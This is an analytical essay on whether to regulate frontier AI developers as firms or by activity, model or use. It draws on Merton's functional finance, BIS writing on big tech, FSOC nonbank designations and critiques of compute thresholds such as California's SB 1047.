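# Entity-Based and Activity-Based Regulation of Frontier AI Developers

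## Regulating firms or what they do, and Merton's functional approach

A legislature that wants to regulate advanced artificial intelligence can write rules for the companies that build the most capable systems, for particular things those companies do, for the AI models themselves, or for how people use them. Lawmakers in the United States already face this choice. By August 2026, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026), three states had enacted statutes on frontier AI, Congress was considering many measures of its own, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. Financial regulators have argued over a similar choice for decades, and much of the vocabulary used in the AI debate comes from them.

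Entity-based regulation applies to a firm because of the kind of firm it is, or constrains the combination of things the firm does. For example, a bank must hold a certain amount of capital because it is a bank. Activity-based regulation constrains one activity considered on its own, whoever performs it. A consumer lending rule that binds banks, shops and websites alike is activity-based.

AI policy also uses the labels "model-based" and "use-based". Model-based regulation applies when a model has a certain property, usually a large amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. US bills most often set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Use-based regulation applies when somebody uses a system for a given purpose, such as hiring or lending, so it falls first on the business that deploys the system. A frontier developer is a company that builds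 some of the most capable AI systems, though statutes define the term more narrowly.

Compute appealed to regulators because training at scale takes scarce chips and energy, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. A government that tracks those resources can see which companies are scaling up and roughly predict what their next models will be able to do. The debate in AI policy has mostly been about whether to regulate models or uses, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed that statutes cover large developers instead. Koonin (2026) distinguishes the domestic application of AI systems, which he thinks governments can feasibly regulate, from the development of ever more capable systems, where he thinks the usual tools work much less well.

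These labels can mislead because a law has both a trigger, the condition that brings someone under it, and duties, the things it then requires. One may concern the company while the other concerns the model. A statute could use a company's size as its trigger and require the company to test each model before release. Another could use a model's training compute as its trigger and require the company to protect employees who report hazards. Two people who disagree about "entity-based regulation" may want the same duties and disagree only about who should owe them.

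### The gap each approach leaves

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) drew a simple picture of the problem when its staff studied shadow banking. The IMF (2014) uses that term for firms or activities that help channel credit from savers to borrowers outside the regular banking system, and so without its formal safety net. The picture is a grid of three types of entity and four types of activity, which makes twelve combinations. Suppose a government regulates everything that entities of type E2 do, and also regulates activity A3 whoever does it. The coverage looks like this:

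| | Activity A1 | Activity A2 | Activity A3 | Activity A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entity E1** | neither rule | neither rule | activity rule | neither rule |
| **Entity E2** | entity rule | entity rule | both rules | entity rule |
| **Entity E3** | neither rule | neither rule | activity rule | neither rule |

If only E2 firms are regulated, A3 can move to E1 firms, which the regulator does not oversee. For example, a capital requirement on bank loans does not cover a private fund that starts making the same loans. If only A3 is regulated, firms can switch from A3 to A2, which no rule covers and which has much the same economic result. The IMF concluded that effective regulation of shadow banking has to cover both activities and entities.

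Both moves are regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or relabelling a business so that lighter rules apply to the same economic substance. Even with both rules in place, six of the twelve cells remain empty, and a firm of type E1 that switches from A3 to A2 escapes both. The grid shows where business could go, but it doesn't show how often business goes there or what the move costs.

The second gap is harder to close. To see that A2 and A3 have "much the same economic result", a regulator needs a way to describe results that does not depend on the activity's name. Robert Merton had already proposed one.

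### Merton's functional perspective

Merton, a financial economist who shared the 1997 Nobel prize for his work on pricing options, wanted to predict how financial institutions would change. *A Functional Perspective of Financial Intermediation* (Merton, 1995) works through examples of such change and their implications for managers and regulators. A companion paper from the same year, *Financial Innovation and the Management and Regulation of Financial Institutions*, addresses regulation directly. *A Conceptual Framework for Analyzing the Financial System* (Merton and Bodie) gives the fullest account of the functional approach and draws on two chapters of a 1995 book from Harvard Business School. Zvi Bodie later wrote that Merton probably inherited the idea from his father, the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who had studied social institutions by asking what function each performed. Bodie's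 essay is collected in *Robert C. Merton and the Science of Finance* (Garcia-Feijóo, Siegel and Kohn, 2020).

The approach rests on two premises. One is that financial functions change less over time, and differ less between countries, than financial institutions do. Merton and Bodie give the example of retirement income, which people everywhere need but which comes from very different providers. In 1992 private pension plans covered 5% of the labour force in Italy, where the state pension replaced more than 70% of final earnings. Private plans covered 92% in Australia, where the state pension was small and a new law had just made employers' plans compulsory. In much of the world, families supported people who had stopped working. A study of pension funds alone would therefore have missed most of the ways people were provided for in retirement.

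The other premise is that institutional form follows function. Innovation and competition push the system over time toward arrangements that perform each function more efficiently. Merton and Bodie (2004), in *The Design of Financial Systems*, put this more formally by taking functions as given and treating institutions as what the theory has to explain.

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, show what the two premises mean for policy. Thrifts made long-term home loans at fixed interest rates and gave small savers a safe place for money they might need soon. When thrifts got into trouble in the 1970s and 1980s, the government spent heavily trying to make them healthy again. Meanwhile, other institutions took over both functions. Mutual funds and pension funds bought mortgages that Wall Street had packaged into securities, and money market funds competed for the savings. Merton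 and Bodie could explain the policy only by assuming that preserving the existing institutions was one of its main aims.

I think the second premise is the weaker of the two if it is read as a claim about every new institution. A newcomer may win business because it performs a function more cheaply or because it has escaped a rule, and the two can look alike from the outside. But that is also a reason to want rules that apply to the function, regardless of who performs it.

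For the financial system as a whole Merton and Bodie listed six functions:

- clearing and settling payments;
- pooling many people's money for large enterprises, and dividing ownership into small shares;
- moving resources across time, between countries and between industries;
- managing risk;
- producing prices that help people elsewhere in the economy make decisions;
- handling the incentive problems that arise when one party knows more than the other, or acts on the other's behalf.

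This led them to a forecast about regulation. Cheap trading and better technology were already blurring the lines between institutions. Insurance companies offered money market funds with cheque-writing. Banks used options and futures to guarantee the value of customers' portfolios. The credit arms of manufacturers, set up to help customers buy the parent's products, had started financing takeovers. If a regulator could no longer tell what an institution did from what it was called, a change in the format of regulation "from institutional to functional seems inevitable", they wrote.

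Functional regulation, in Merton's sense, applies the same rules to products that serve the same economic function, whatever institution provides them. Merton and Bodie expected this to leave firms less to gain from lobbying for special rules or capturing their own regulator. They also expected that when a function moved to a new kind of institution, the legislature would not have to rewrite the rules or reorganise the agencies.

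### Eleven ways to make one investment

Merton and Bodie's best-known illustration is an investor who wants a levered position in the Standard & Poor's 500, an index of large American companies. A levered position is larger than the money she puts in. With $10,000 of her own and $20,000 of borrowed money, she can hold $30,000 of shares. Before interest, she gains $300, or 3% of her stake, if the index rises 1%, and loses the same amount if it falls 1%. They counted eleven ways to take such a position. The right-hand column lists the typical provider of each.

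| Route | Typical provider |
|---|---|
| 1. Buy the shares, partly on credit from a broker ("on margin") | Broker |
| 2. Borrow from a bank and buy an index fund | Mutual fund and bank |
| 3. Buy index futures, standardised contracts to trade at a later date | Futures exchange |
| 4. Sign a forward, a private contract of the same kind | Investment or commercial bank |
| 5. Sign a swap: receive the index's return, pay a standard interest rate | Investment or commercial bank |
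| 6. Buy call options and sell put options on an exchange | Options exchange |
| 7. Do the same with privately negotiated options | Investment or commercial bank |
| 8. Buy a note that pays according to the index, using short-term borrowing secured on the note | Investment bank |
| 9. Buy a bank certificate of deposit whose payments follow the index | Commercial bank |
| 10. Buy a trust that holds the index on margin, or buy only the part of it that receives the capital gains | Broker |
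| 11. Borrow to buy an annuity whose return follows the index | Insurance company |

The equivalence is partly arithmetic. A call option gives its owner the right to buy at a fixed price K, and a put gives its owner the right to sell at K. If the index finishes at S, someone who has bought a call and sold a put, both at K, ends up with max(S − K, 0) − max(K − S, 0), which always equals S − K. With K at 100, she gains 10 if the index finishes at 110 and loses 10 if it finishes at 90. A forward contract to buy at K has the same payoff, so routes 4, 6 and 7 are the same investment.

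The law did not treat the eleven routes as a single investment. Merton and Bodie counted six kinds of institution involved in the United States alone, and the regulators included the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for securities, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission for futures, the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency for banks, and state commissions for insurance.

Suppose one of these agencies decides that investors are borrowing too much and tightens the rules on routes 1 and 3. The investor who wanted $30,000 of exposure still wants it, so she, or more likely a fund acting for her, switches to a swap or a linked note. Total leverage in the system hardly changes, and the agency has moved the risk to where it has no authority to look. Merton and Bodie thought it obvious that regulating only two or three of the eleven routes would not work.

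Regulating only one of two transactions that serve the same purpose can increase risk. Before swaps became common, companies got similar results from parallel loans, in which each side lent to the other. If one side defaulted, the principal and all the interest were at stake. In a swap, the parties exchange only the difference between two streams of interest, so far less is at risk. A regulator who required collateral for swaps but not for parallel loans might drive companies back to the loans, leaving the system with more risk than before the rule.

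Regulators did not solve this problem in the 1990s. The law firm Perkins Coie observed that a later SEC proposal would let ordinary investors buy funds with three-to-one leverage, while the margin rules for their own brokerage accounts allowed less. The SEC could not simply align the two, because the Federal Reserve set the margin rules. An investor who wanted more leverage than her account allowed therefore had a reason to use the fund.

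Still, different rules do not always produce very different costs. *Margin Requirements Across Equity-Related Instruments*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, simulated identical positions built from different combinations of shares and derivatives to compare what their margin requirements cost. It found the playing field more level than the headline requirements suggest. (In this debate, a level playing field means that competitors offering the same service face the same rules.) The eleven routes therefore show that investors can switch, but the strength of their motive depends on the true cost of each rule, which has to be measured case by case.

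### Why a function is not quite an activity

It would be easy to read Merton as an early advocate of activity-based regulation. He was close to it, but lending shows the difference. Most people would call lending a single activity. Merton and Bodie split it in two with an identity:

**risky loan + loan guarantee = default-free loan**

Suppose a borrower promises to pay $105 in a year. If the promise were certain and the safe interest rate were 5%, it would be worth $100 today. Because the borrower might default, lenders will pay only $96 for it, so a guarantee covering any shortfall would be worth $4. A lender who hands over $96 is therefore in the same position as one who makes a perfectly safe loan of $100 and charges $4 to insure it. The loan and the insurance serve two of the six functions, moving resources across time and managing risk. A bond with the top credit rating is nearly all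 safe loan, while a "junk" bond includes much more insurance.

Two different activities can also serve the same function. American insurers sell policies that protect holders of municipal bonds if the city defaults. An options exchange could offer put options on the same bonds, which would let holders sell at a fixed price whatever happened to the city. Merton and Bodie call these options a perfect substitute for the insurance, but insurance regulators would have no authority over the exchange, since options are not insurance and an exchange is not an insurer. Merton and Bodie add in a footnote that an ordinary put pays out for any fall in the bond's price, even one unrelated to default, so the exchange would have to adjust the contract to match the insurance exactly.

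A rule on "lending" would thus miss the insurer that sells guarantees without lending, and a rule on "insurance" would miss the exchange. A functional rule on bearing default risk would, in principle, reach them all. In the IMF's grid, it would treat A2 and A3 as the same whenever they serve the same function. But somebody has to judge when two products serve the same function, and a function is much harder to write into a statute than an activity.

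Merton and Bodie were willing to take the functional approach as far as redesigning deposit insurance. Banks fund risky loans with government-insured deposits, and that mismatch makes deposit insurance risky for the insurer. They proposed requiring anyone who offers insured deposits to back them fully with Treasury bills or the equivalent. Mutual funds could then offer insured deposits on the same terms as banks. A bank could still make risky loans within the same company, provided the loans did not back the deposits, and lending would need far fewer restrictions.

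The plan depends on separating the functions, so that once the deposits are safe, the company's other activities no longer matter. This is quite plausible for deposits backed by Treasury bills. It is much less obvious for a company whose activities depend on each other, and researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, later argued that some risks come from the combination of activities.

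### What Merton and Bodie warned about

Merton and Bodie did not think functional regulation would be easy. The eleven routes show why rules must be comprehensive, but also how much a comprehensive rule would have to cover. Six kinds of institution would need to accept the same treatment from authorities that Congress and the states had set up separately. Measurement was another obstacle. A swap usually has a value of zero on the day the parties sign it, so it does not appear on a conventional balance sheet, even though it may have completely changed the firm's risks. They thought truly effective regulation would be difficult until accountants could record risk as well as value.

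The other warning is about giving each function a single regulator, which is the obvious administrative answer. Merton and Bodie asked whether this might create a new systemic risk, and compared it to crossing the English Channel. If aeroplanes are the only way across and one authority governs all flights, fog stops everybody, however many airlines there are. A mistaken forecast of fog does the same if the authority acts on it. If there is also a tunnel and a hovercraft, each with its own regulator, all three are unlikely to stop at once.

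The chance that all three routes close at once depends on whether they close for separate reasons. If each closes on 5% of days, independently of the others, all three close together on about one day in 8,000. If one storm can close all three, having three routes helps less. Financial institutions that hold the same assets or borrow from one another are more likely to fail together than the analogy implies.

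Merton and Bodie granted that having several channels complicates a regulator's work, but answered that the system exists to serve its users, not to make regulation convenient. The separate regulators in their proposal would limit the damage from any one agency's mistake, but nothing would keep their rules consistent. Once the rules diverged, investors would again have a reason to shop among the eleven routes for favorable rules.

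## Why BIS authors want rules for whole firms as well as for activities

An obvious remedy for the eleven routes to one investment is to apply the same rules to everyone who offers the same service. Banks turned this idea, which is close to Merton's functional regulation, into the slogan "same activity, same regulation". They had a commercial reason to promote it, because big tech groups, meaning large technology companies that also offer financial services, had moved into payments and lending. A bank's payments subsidiary typically had to meet prudential rules, which are meant to keep a firm able to pay its debts, while a technology company's did not. Regulators came to like the slogan too, because they wanted to stop companies outside their reach from doing regulated business. Relaxing the rules for banks would have resolved the banks' complaint but not this concern.

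In *Regulating fintech* (2021), Fernando Restoy rejected the slogan as a general rule. Restoy chaired the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and was giving his own views to a working group of the European Parliament. He agreed that a level playing field matters, but not that it overrides every other aim. His main example was lending. One firm may lend its owners' money, another may lend money borrowed in the markets, and a bank lends deposits that the public may want back at any moment. Even if the loans are identical, the danger to others when a lender gets into trouble depends on where it got the money.

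### Sorting rules by what they are for

Restoy's alternative was to take the goals of regulation one at a time and ask whether the risk depends on who performs the activity.

He saw no reason to treat providers differently for consumer protection and the prevention of money laundering. A misleading loan contract harms the borrower equally whether it comes from a bank or a phone app, so activity-based rules are suitable. He wanted entity-based rules for financial stability, because the risk depends on what else the firm does and how it funds itself.

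Restoy wanted to add entity-based rules for big tech to the general rules already in place for competition and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running). Competition authorities mostly applied broad principles to a company's conduct after the fact, case by case. But a company that sells both an operating system and a browser can squeeze out rivals in ways that a company with only a browser can't, and a ruling may come after the rivals have gone. He therefore favoured setting limits in advance on how the largest platforms use data and bundle services. For resilience, he wanted requirements that cover all of a group's activities, like those banks already had.

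This sorting follows the criterion that a firm needs entity-based rules when its activities create risk in combination as well as individually. The rules therefore have to cover the whole group, however it divides its business among subsidiaries. Otherwise the group could split a risky combination between two companies that each look harmless.

Restoy also thought switching to activity-based rules would achieve very little. Big tech groups already needed licences for payments and similar services, and they already had to follow the rules on consumer protection and money laundering. The unequal treatment he found there was mostly in enforcement, since supervisors seemed to be stricter with banks than with their competitors. He suggested organising supervisors by objective instead of by industry, which would make enforcement more even without changing the rules.

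### Companies that do many things at once

The case for regulating a combination of activities is clearest in big tech. Crisanto, Ehrentraud and Fabian (2021), in *Big techs in finance*, studied eleven such groups, including Amazon, Tencent and Ant, the finance company linked to the Chinese retailer Alibaba. They described a loop in which users generate data, data improve the services, and better services attract more users. An online marketplace, for example, has records of what each merchant sells and can use them to decide which merchants to lend to. The loans help those merchants stock more goods, which brings in more shoppers and produces more records.

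The loop can work quickly. Ant's credit-scoring service reached 100 million users in eleven months. A business can also be important to a country even when it is a small part of the group that owns it. In 2018 financial services brought in only about 11% of big tech revenues, but big tech firms in China processed payments equal to 38% of the country's GDP that year.

Licences fit this kind of company badly because a subsidiary holds the licence and the group does not. All eleven groups had at least one subsidiary with a payments licence somewhere. The authority that issued the licence examines the payments company, but other authorities, or none, oversee the group's marketplace and the cloud business that both run on. Problems in one part of the group can still affect the others. A heavy fine or a scandal at the parent may drive customers away from the payments service. A failure in the cloud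 business could stop the group's own payments and also disrupt the banks that rent the same computers.

Partnerships between technology companies and banks add a different problem. In some, the technology company finds and chooses the borrowers while the bank carries the loans. The company loses nothing when borrowers default, so it has less reason to check them.

Crisanto and colleagues likened a purely activity-based approach to regulating the parts of an interconnected system while ignoring the system as a whole. Their figures show how fast big tech groups can grow. They reasoned about how a group's troubles might spread through a financial system, but cited no case in which this had happened.

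### Separate the finance business, or regulate the whole group

Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Big tech regulation*, explored how entity-based rules for such groups might work. They briefly considered keeping big tech out of regulated finance altogether, much as US law keeps most banks out of commerce, but rejected the idea because the public would lose useful services. They were left with two designs, segregation and inclusion.

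Under segregation, a group must move all its financial business into a separate holding company, which must meet capital and other requirements for all the businesses under it. Regulators also control what passes between the holding company and the rest of the group. In the strictest version, they limit lending between the two sides, ban shared technology platforms, severely restrict the sharing of customer data, and require a governance structure that keeps the parent from pressuring the finance side. In 2015 the Federal Reserve set a partial precedent by restricting transactions between General Electric's finance arm and its other businesses.

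Inclusion lets the group stay connected but makes the parent company responsible for the connections. The parent would have to meet requirements on governance, conduct of business and operational resilience across the whole group. The financial businesses might still sit under one holding company, but it would not be ring-fenced from the rest of the group. Capital and liquidity requirements for the entire group would apply only in some cases, because most of the risks that concerned Ehrentraud and colleagues come from shared data and systems, and more capital does little to reduce those risks.

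Segregation is simpler to supervise. But big tech groups are good at finance largely because they share data internally, so strict separation might remove their reason to offer financial services, and the result would resemble the ban the BIS authors had just rejected. Separation may also fail when it is needed most, because customers and lenders may not distinguish between subsidiaries if the parent is collapsing.

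Inclusion keeps more of the benefits, but supervisors would have to understand a very complicated company, and the burden could be out of proportion if its financial business is small. Someone also has to decide which groups to include. Ehrentraud and colleagues mentioned thresholds of 20% of a group's assets or revenues, or $5 billion of assets, as illustrations. A group that earned 11% of its revenue from finance would fall below the 20% revenue threshold even if it ran one of a country's main payment systems, so there is good reason to use several thresholds and include any group that meets one of them. Ehrentraud and colleagues conceded that groups can easily arrange their business to stay below a particular threshold. Companies could therefore still engage in regulatory arbitrage under entity-based rules.

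### A definition that ignores who is covered

The BIS authors used "entity-based" in different ways. Crisanto and colleagues, following Restoy, used it for requirements on institutions that hold a particular licence or charter. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, thought imprecision had undermined the debate and proposed a sharper definition for rules meant to protect financial stability. Their definition depends on what a rule constrains and which facts determine how strict it is.

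The BIS authors define an activity-based rule as one that constrains a single activity and whose strictness depends only on facts about that activity. An entity-based rule refers to more than one part of a firm's balance sheet, so it constrains a combination of activities. These definitions do not depend on which firms must obey the rule.

Under the definition used by Borio and colleagues, an operational standard for payments that is stricter for providers with a large market share is activity-based. Although it treats big companies differently, a provider's share of payments is a fact about payments. A cap on mortgage size that applies only to banks is also activity-based. The older definition would make it entity-based, because it classifies a rule by what triggers it. Borio and colleagues classify a rule by the duty it imposes.

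A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based on both definitions because it compares the bank's risk-adjusted lending with how the bank has funded itself. The countercyclical buffer is a less obvious case, because regulators raise this extra capital requirement in response to an activity, when credit across the whole economy is growing too fast. But the buffer still ties a bank's required capital to its assets, and Borio and colleagues count it as entity-based.

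The BIS authors found that official descriptions don't reliably show whether a rule is activity-based or entity-based. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, described its policy for investment funds as activity-based. But the liquidity and leverage requirements on mutual funds apply to each fund's whole balance sheet, much as the requirements on banks do.

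The definition also weakens the slogan's implication that firms will be treated equally. If one company handles 60% of a country's payments and another handles 1%, an outage at the larger company does far more damage. A rule meant to protect the payment system should therefore impose stricter requirements on the larger company. That puts the larger company at a competitive disadvantage, even though the rule covers only payments.

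Borio and colleagues choose between the two kinds of rule by asking where the trouble would start. If an activity can break down while the firms performing it survive, and regulators can constrain that activity effectively on its own, they should regulate the activity. If the activity stops because firms fail, they should regulate the firms. "Failure" here includes any disruption of a firm's work that could affect financial stability, such as a long outage at a solvent company.

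Derivatives trading is an activity that can run into trouble even if no firm goes bankrupt. Traders must post collateral, called margin, and the required amount rises when prices swing sharply. In March 2020 this led each trader to protect its own cash, which is sensible for one firm but can hurt the whole market when everyone does it. Borio and colleagues wanted margin requirements that account for this effect, which would still be activity-based rules.

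### Two lenders with the same loans

In the opposite case, the danger lies in the firm. Suppose a regulator caps mortgages at 80% of the value of the house (a loan-to-value cap). Lender A and Lender B each lend 100 against houses worth 125, so both are exactly at the cap. They differ only in how they raised the money. Equity is the part of that money that belongs to the owners, and it absorbs losses first.

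| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the houses | 125 | 125 |
| Owed to depositors and other creditors | 97 | 50 |
| Equity | 3 | 50 |
| Loans after a loss of 4 | 96 | 96 |
| Equity after a loss of 4 | −1 | 46 |

After the loss, Lender A owes 97 and has 96, so it is bankrupt. Lender B has lost 8% of its equity and stays in business. The loan-to-value cap is the same for both lenders because it depends only on the loan and the house, which are identical.

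A capital requirement could force each lender to hold equity of at least 8% of its loans. Lender A could then raise another 5 from its owners or cut its lending to 37.5, the most that its 3 of equity would support. If it raised the 5, it would have equity of 8 against loans of 100 and would survive the loss with 4 of equity left. This rule is entity-based in Borio and colleagues' sense because it ties lending to funding.

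The cap is still useful because it makes a loss of 4 less likely for both lenders. If a borrower defaults, the lender gets its money back as long as the house sells for at least 80% of its original value, ignoring the costs of the sale. If the loss happens anyway, each lender's capital determines whether it survives. Borio and colleagues therefore recommend using loan-to-value caps and capital requirements together.

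The table doesn't show whether Lender A's bankruptcy would matter to anyone beyond its creditors. If it is one small lender among hundreds, its customers can go to Lender B, but if it makes a third of the country's mortgages, lending may stop when it fails. In that case, there is an argument for asking it to hold more than 8%.

### The American experience with firms that are not banks

US law provides for both approaches. Firms that were not ordinary banks did much of the damage in the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, and its other voting members include the heads of the main federal financial regulators. The Council can designate a nonbank financial company by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. Designation puts the company under the Federal Reserve's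 supervision and additional prudential standards. One ground for designation is that the company's "mix of the activities" could threaten financial stability, which is very close to the criterion Restoy stated a decade later.

The Council designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential Financial and MetLife, and General Electric's finance arm, GE Capital. None kept the status for long, and the last lost it during Donald Trump's first term, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The Council released GE Capital in 2016, after it sold off much of its business, then AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. MetLife, designated in December 2014, challenged the decision in court and won in 2016, and the Council stopped contesting the ruling in 2018.

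In 2019 the Council adopted guidance under which it would consider designating a company only if regulators could not deal with the risk by addressing the activity. A reasonable argument for this was that existing regulators usually know their own markets better than a council does, and that designation can distort competition. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes the complaint that undesignated rivals could keep selling the same products without the added costs.

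Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019), in *Regulating Entities and Activities*, called the shift from entity-based to activity-based regulation "deeply misguided". They argued that the danger a firm poses comes from how its activities and its risk management interact, so a regulator who reviews each activity separately could miss it. At AIG, for example, one part of the company had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, while another had lent out securities and invested the cash collateral in mortgages. When the housing market fell, both needed cash at the same time.

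They also objected that the Council has no power to regulate an activity itself and can only make nonbinding recommendations to the agencies that do. By 2019 it had used its power to recommend once, when it proposed money market fund reforms in 2012, and the SEC responded with milder rules of its own. Kress and colleagues still thought activity-based rules were better suited to cases where many firms make the same bet, and to preventing arbitrage. They wanted Congress to keep designation and also give a single financial stability regulator the power to make activity-based rules.

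The Council dropped its activities-first approach in 2023, but no designations followed. CIGFO, a council of inspectors general, found in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had selected no company for designation in that time and that other committees were watching for risks. The lack of designations could mean that no company was dangerous enough, or that the Council no longer wanted to designate one.

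The Council's members have since openly turned against designating nonbanks. In a 2025 SEC statement, chairman Paul Atkins called nonbank designation "misguided from the start" and warned that an activist Council could use it to punish companies. In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose a return to looking at activities first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* that the Council would no longer begin by singling out individual firms.

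The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), would make designation much harder. The Council would first have to show that the expected benefits justify the costs, and as part of that assess how likely the company is to get into serious financial distress. It would also have to find a threat of "severe damage" to the wider economy, a higher bar than the 2023 standard. The company would get a chance to fix the problem before the Council acted.

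The Council expects to address risks from activities mostly through informal measures, such as sharing information among regulators. It could also notify an agency of a risk and ask for a written plan, but its formal recommendations would remain nonbinding. The proposal therefore does little to answer the practical objection that Kress and colleagues raised in 2019. If an agency is slow to respond, the Council can still designate a company, but only after more steps than before, and designation is of little use once the company is failing.

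At its July meeting, the Council heard a summary of the public comments and was still working on a final version, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the 29 September meeting, reports votes only on the Council's budget and the minutes of its previous meeting. The 2023 guidance, which lets the Council begin with either firms or activities, was still in place, and the Council had not designated any company since MetLife in 2014.

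## The objections to regulating AI models or AI uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against the two familiar approaches, regulating AI models and regulating AI uses, before they make their case for regulating AI developers as firms. Their example of model-based regulation is California's SB 1047, from 2024, and their example of use-based regulation is Texas's HB 1709, from 2025. Neither bill became law. They accept that some rules on models and uses may be worth having, but they think neither models nor uses should be the main trigger for regulating the most advanced systems.

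### What SB 1047 would have counted

SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sought damages from developers who didn't. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, which Ball and Ramakrishnan incorrectly describe as 10^26 operations per second. A cluster of chips that performs 10^20 operations per second would reach the threshold in about twelve days.

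The legislature changed the definition considerably, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered models likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly removed that provision and limited coverage to models whose training also cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing.

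A model had to meet only one of the two tests in the May version, but both of the tests in the final version. The May version would have caught capable models that needed little compute, while the final version would have avoided covering ordinary models as compute got cheaper. If prices halved, a training run that used to cost $120 million would cost $60 million and fall outside the law, whatever the model could do. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

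### How o1 weakened the proxy

Training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a proxy for its risk. Compute tracked capabilities well while developers improved their models mainly through more pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Then OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train o1 to reason at length before answering. The longer o1 reasoned, the better it did on many tasks. Two users of the same model could therefore get quite different capabilities from it, even though its training compute was the same.

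OpenAI released a smaller version, o1-mini, alongside o1. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and it was almost certainly below the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Microsoft research suggesting that o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure may be mistaken. Leading models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. On those numbers, o1-mini's pretraining took

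**6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,**

or about a eleventh of the threshold. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, but it would have to be too low by a factor of eleven to change the answer. The May version of SB 1047 might have covered o1-mini anyway, because its second route depended on performance.

OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that OpenAI released o1 shortly after the veto, but only the full version came out afterwards, in December. The evidence against the trigger was therefore already public when Newsom made his decision, though the argument doesn't depend on the order.

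### Which operations count?

Even a regulator who accepted training compute as a proxy would have to define what counts toward it. Developers now train models partly on synthetic data produced by other models. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^25 operations generating data and 8 × 10^25 training a model on it. The model is over the threshold if the law counts both figures, which total 1.1 × 10^26, but under it if the law counts only the second.

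Failed runs raise a similar question. Suppose a company plans a run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations, the run crashes at 60%, and the company restarts from a copy saved at 50%. The chips do 110% of the planned work, or 1.045 × 10^26 operations, but the company discards the work done between 50% and 60%.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say such questions have too many possible answers. Two states with the same threshold might count differently, so the law could cover a model in one state but not in the other. Companies would also have a reason to count in ways that keep their models under the threshold. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI, compare this with the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large transactions into smaller ones.

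These puzzles matter only for models near the compute threshold. A company that has used 10^27 operations is covered however the regulator treats a crashed run. But a company can choose to stay near the threshold, so the problem may be more common than it looks.

### The defence of compute thresholds

Toner and Fist thought compute thresholds useful despite these problems. Compute is easier to define, measure and verify than the alternatives, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, who can't afford such large training runs. Bullock and colleagues add that a developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, so it knows early whether the law will apply, whereas capabilities can't be tested until the model exists.

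A threshold can also be one part of a broader definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The Commission could therefore have designated a model like o1-mini without a new law.

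Regulators can also update the compute threshold, but this addresses only part of the problem. Suppose model X took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and model Y took 10^25 but is more dangerous because of how its developer trained it. No compute threshold can include Y and exclude X. Lowering the threshold enough to include Y would also bring in every harmless model between the two, and Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a regulator with few technical staff would then spend its time on the wrong models.

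The defence is therefore strongest when the threshold decides only who must report to the government or run tests. Requiring reports on a harmless model wastes some money and time, but requiring a licence for it could keep it off the market. Toner and Fist expected such strict rules to give developers the strongest reason to avoid the threshold.

### Why not regulate dangerous capabilities directly?

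Ball and Ramakrishnan object that covering models based on their capabilities, rather than a proxy, would reward developers for not finding out what their models can do. Suppose a law covers any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a thorough test will reveal this capability. If the resulting legal duties would cost the company $50 million, the test has an expected cost of $15 million on top of the price of running it. A company that doesn't test pays nothing and can truthfully say that it knows of no danger.

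This would be especially damaging because much of what the public knows about these risks still comes from the developers' own research. A law could require the tests, but it would then need another trigger, such as compute or company size, to determine who must run them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that dangerous tendencies may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. In a footnote, they cautiously allow that a law might impose duties on a developer whose system clearly shows a highly dangerous capability.

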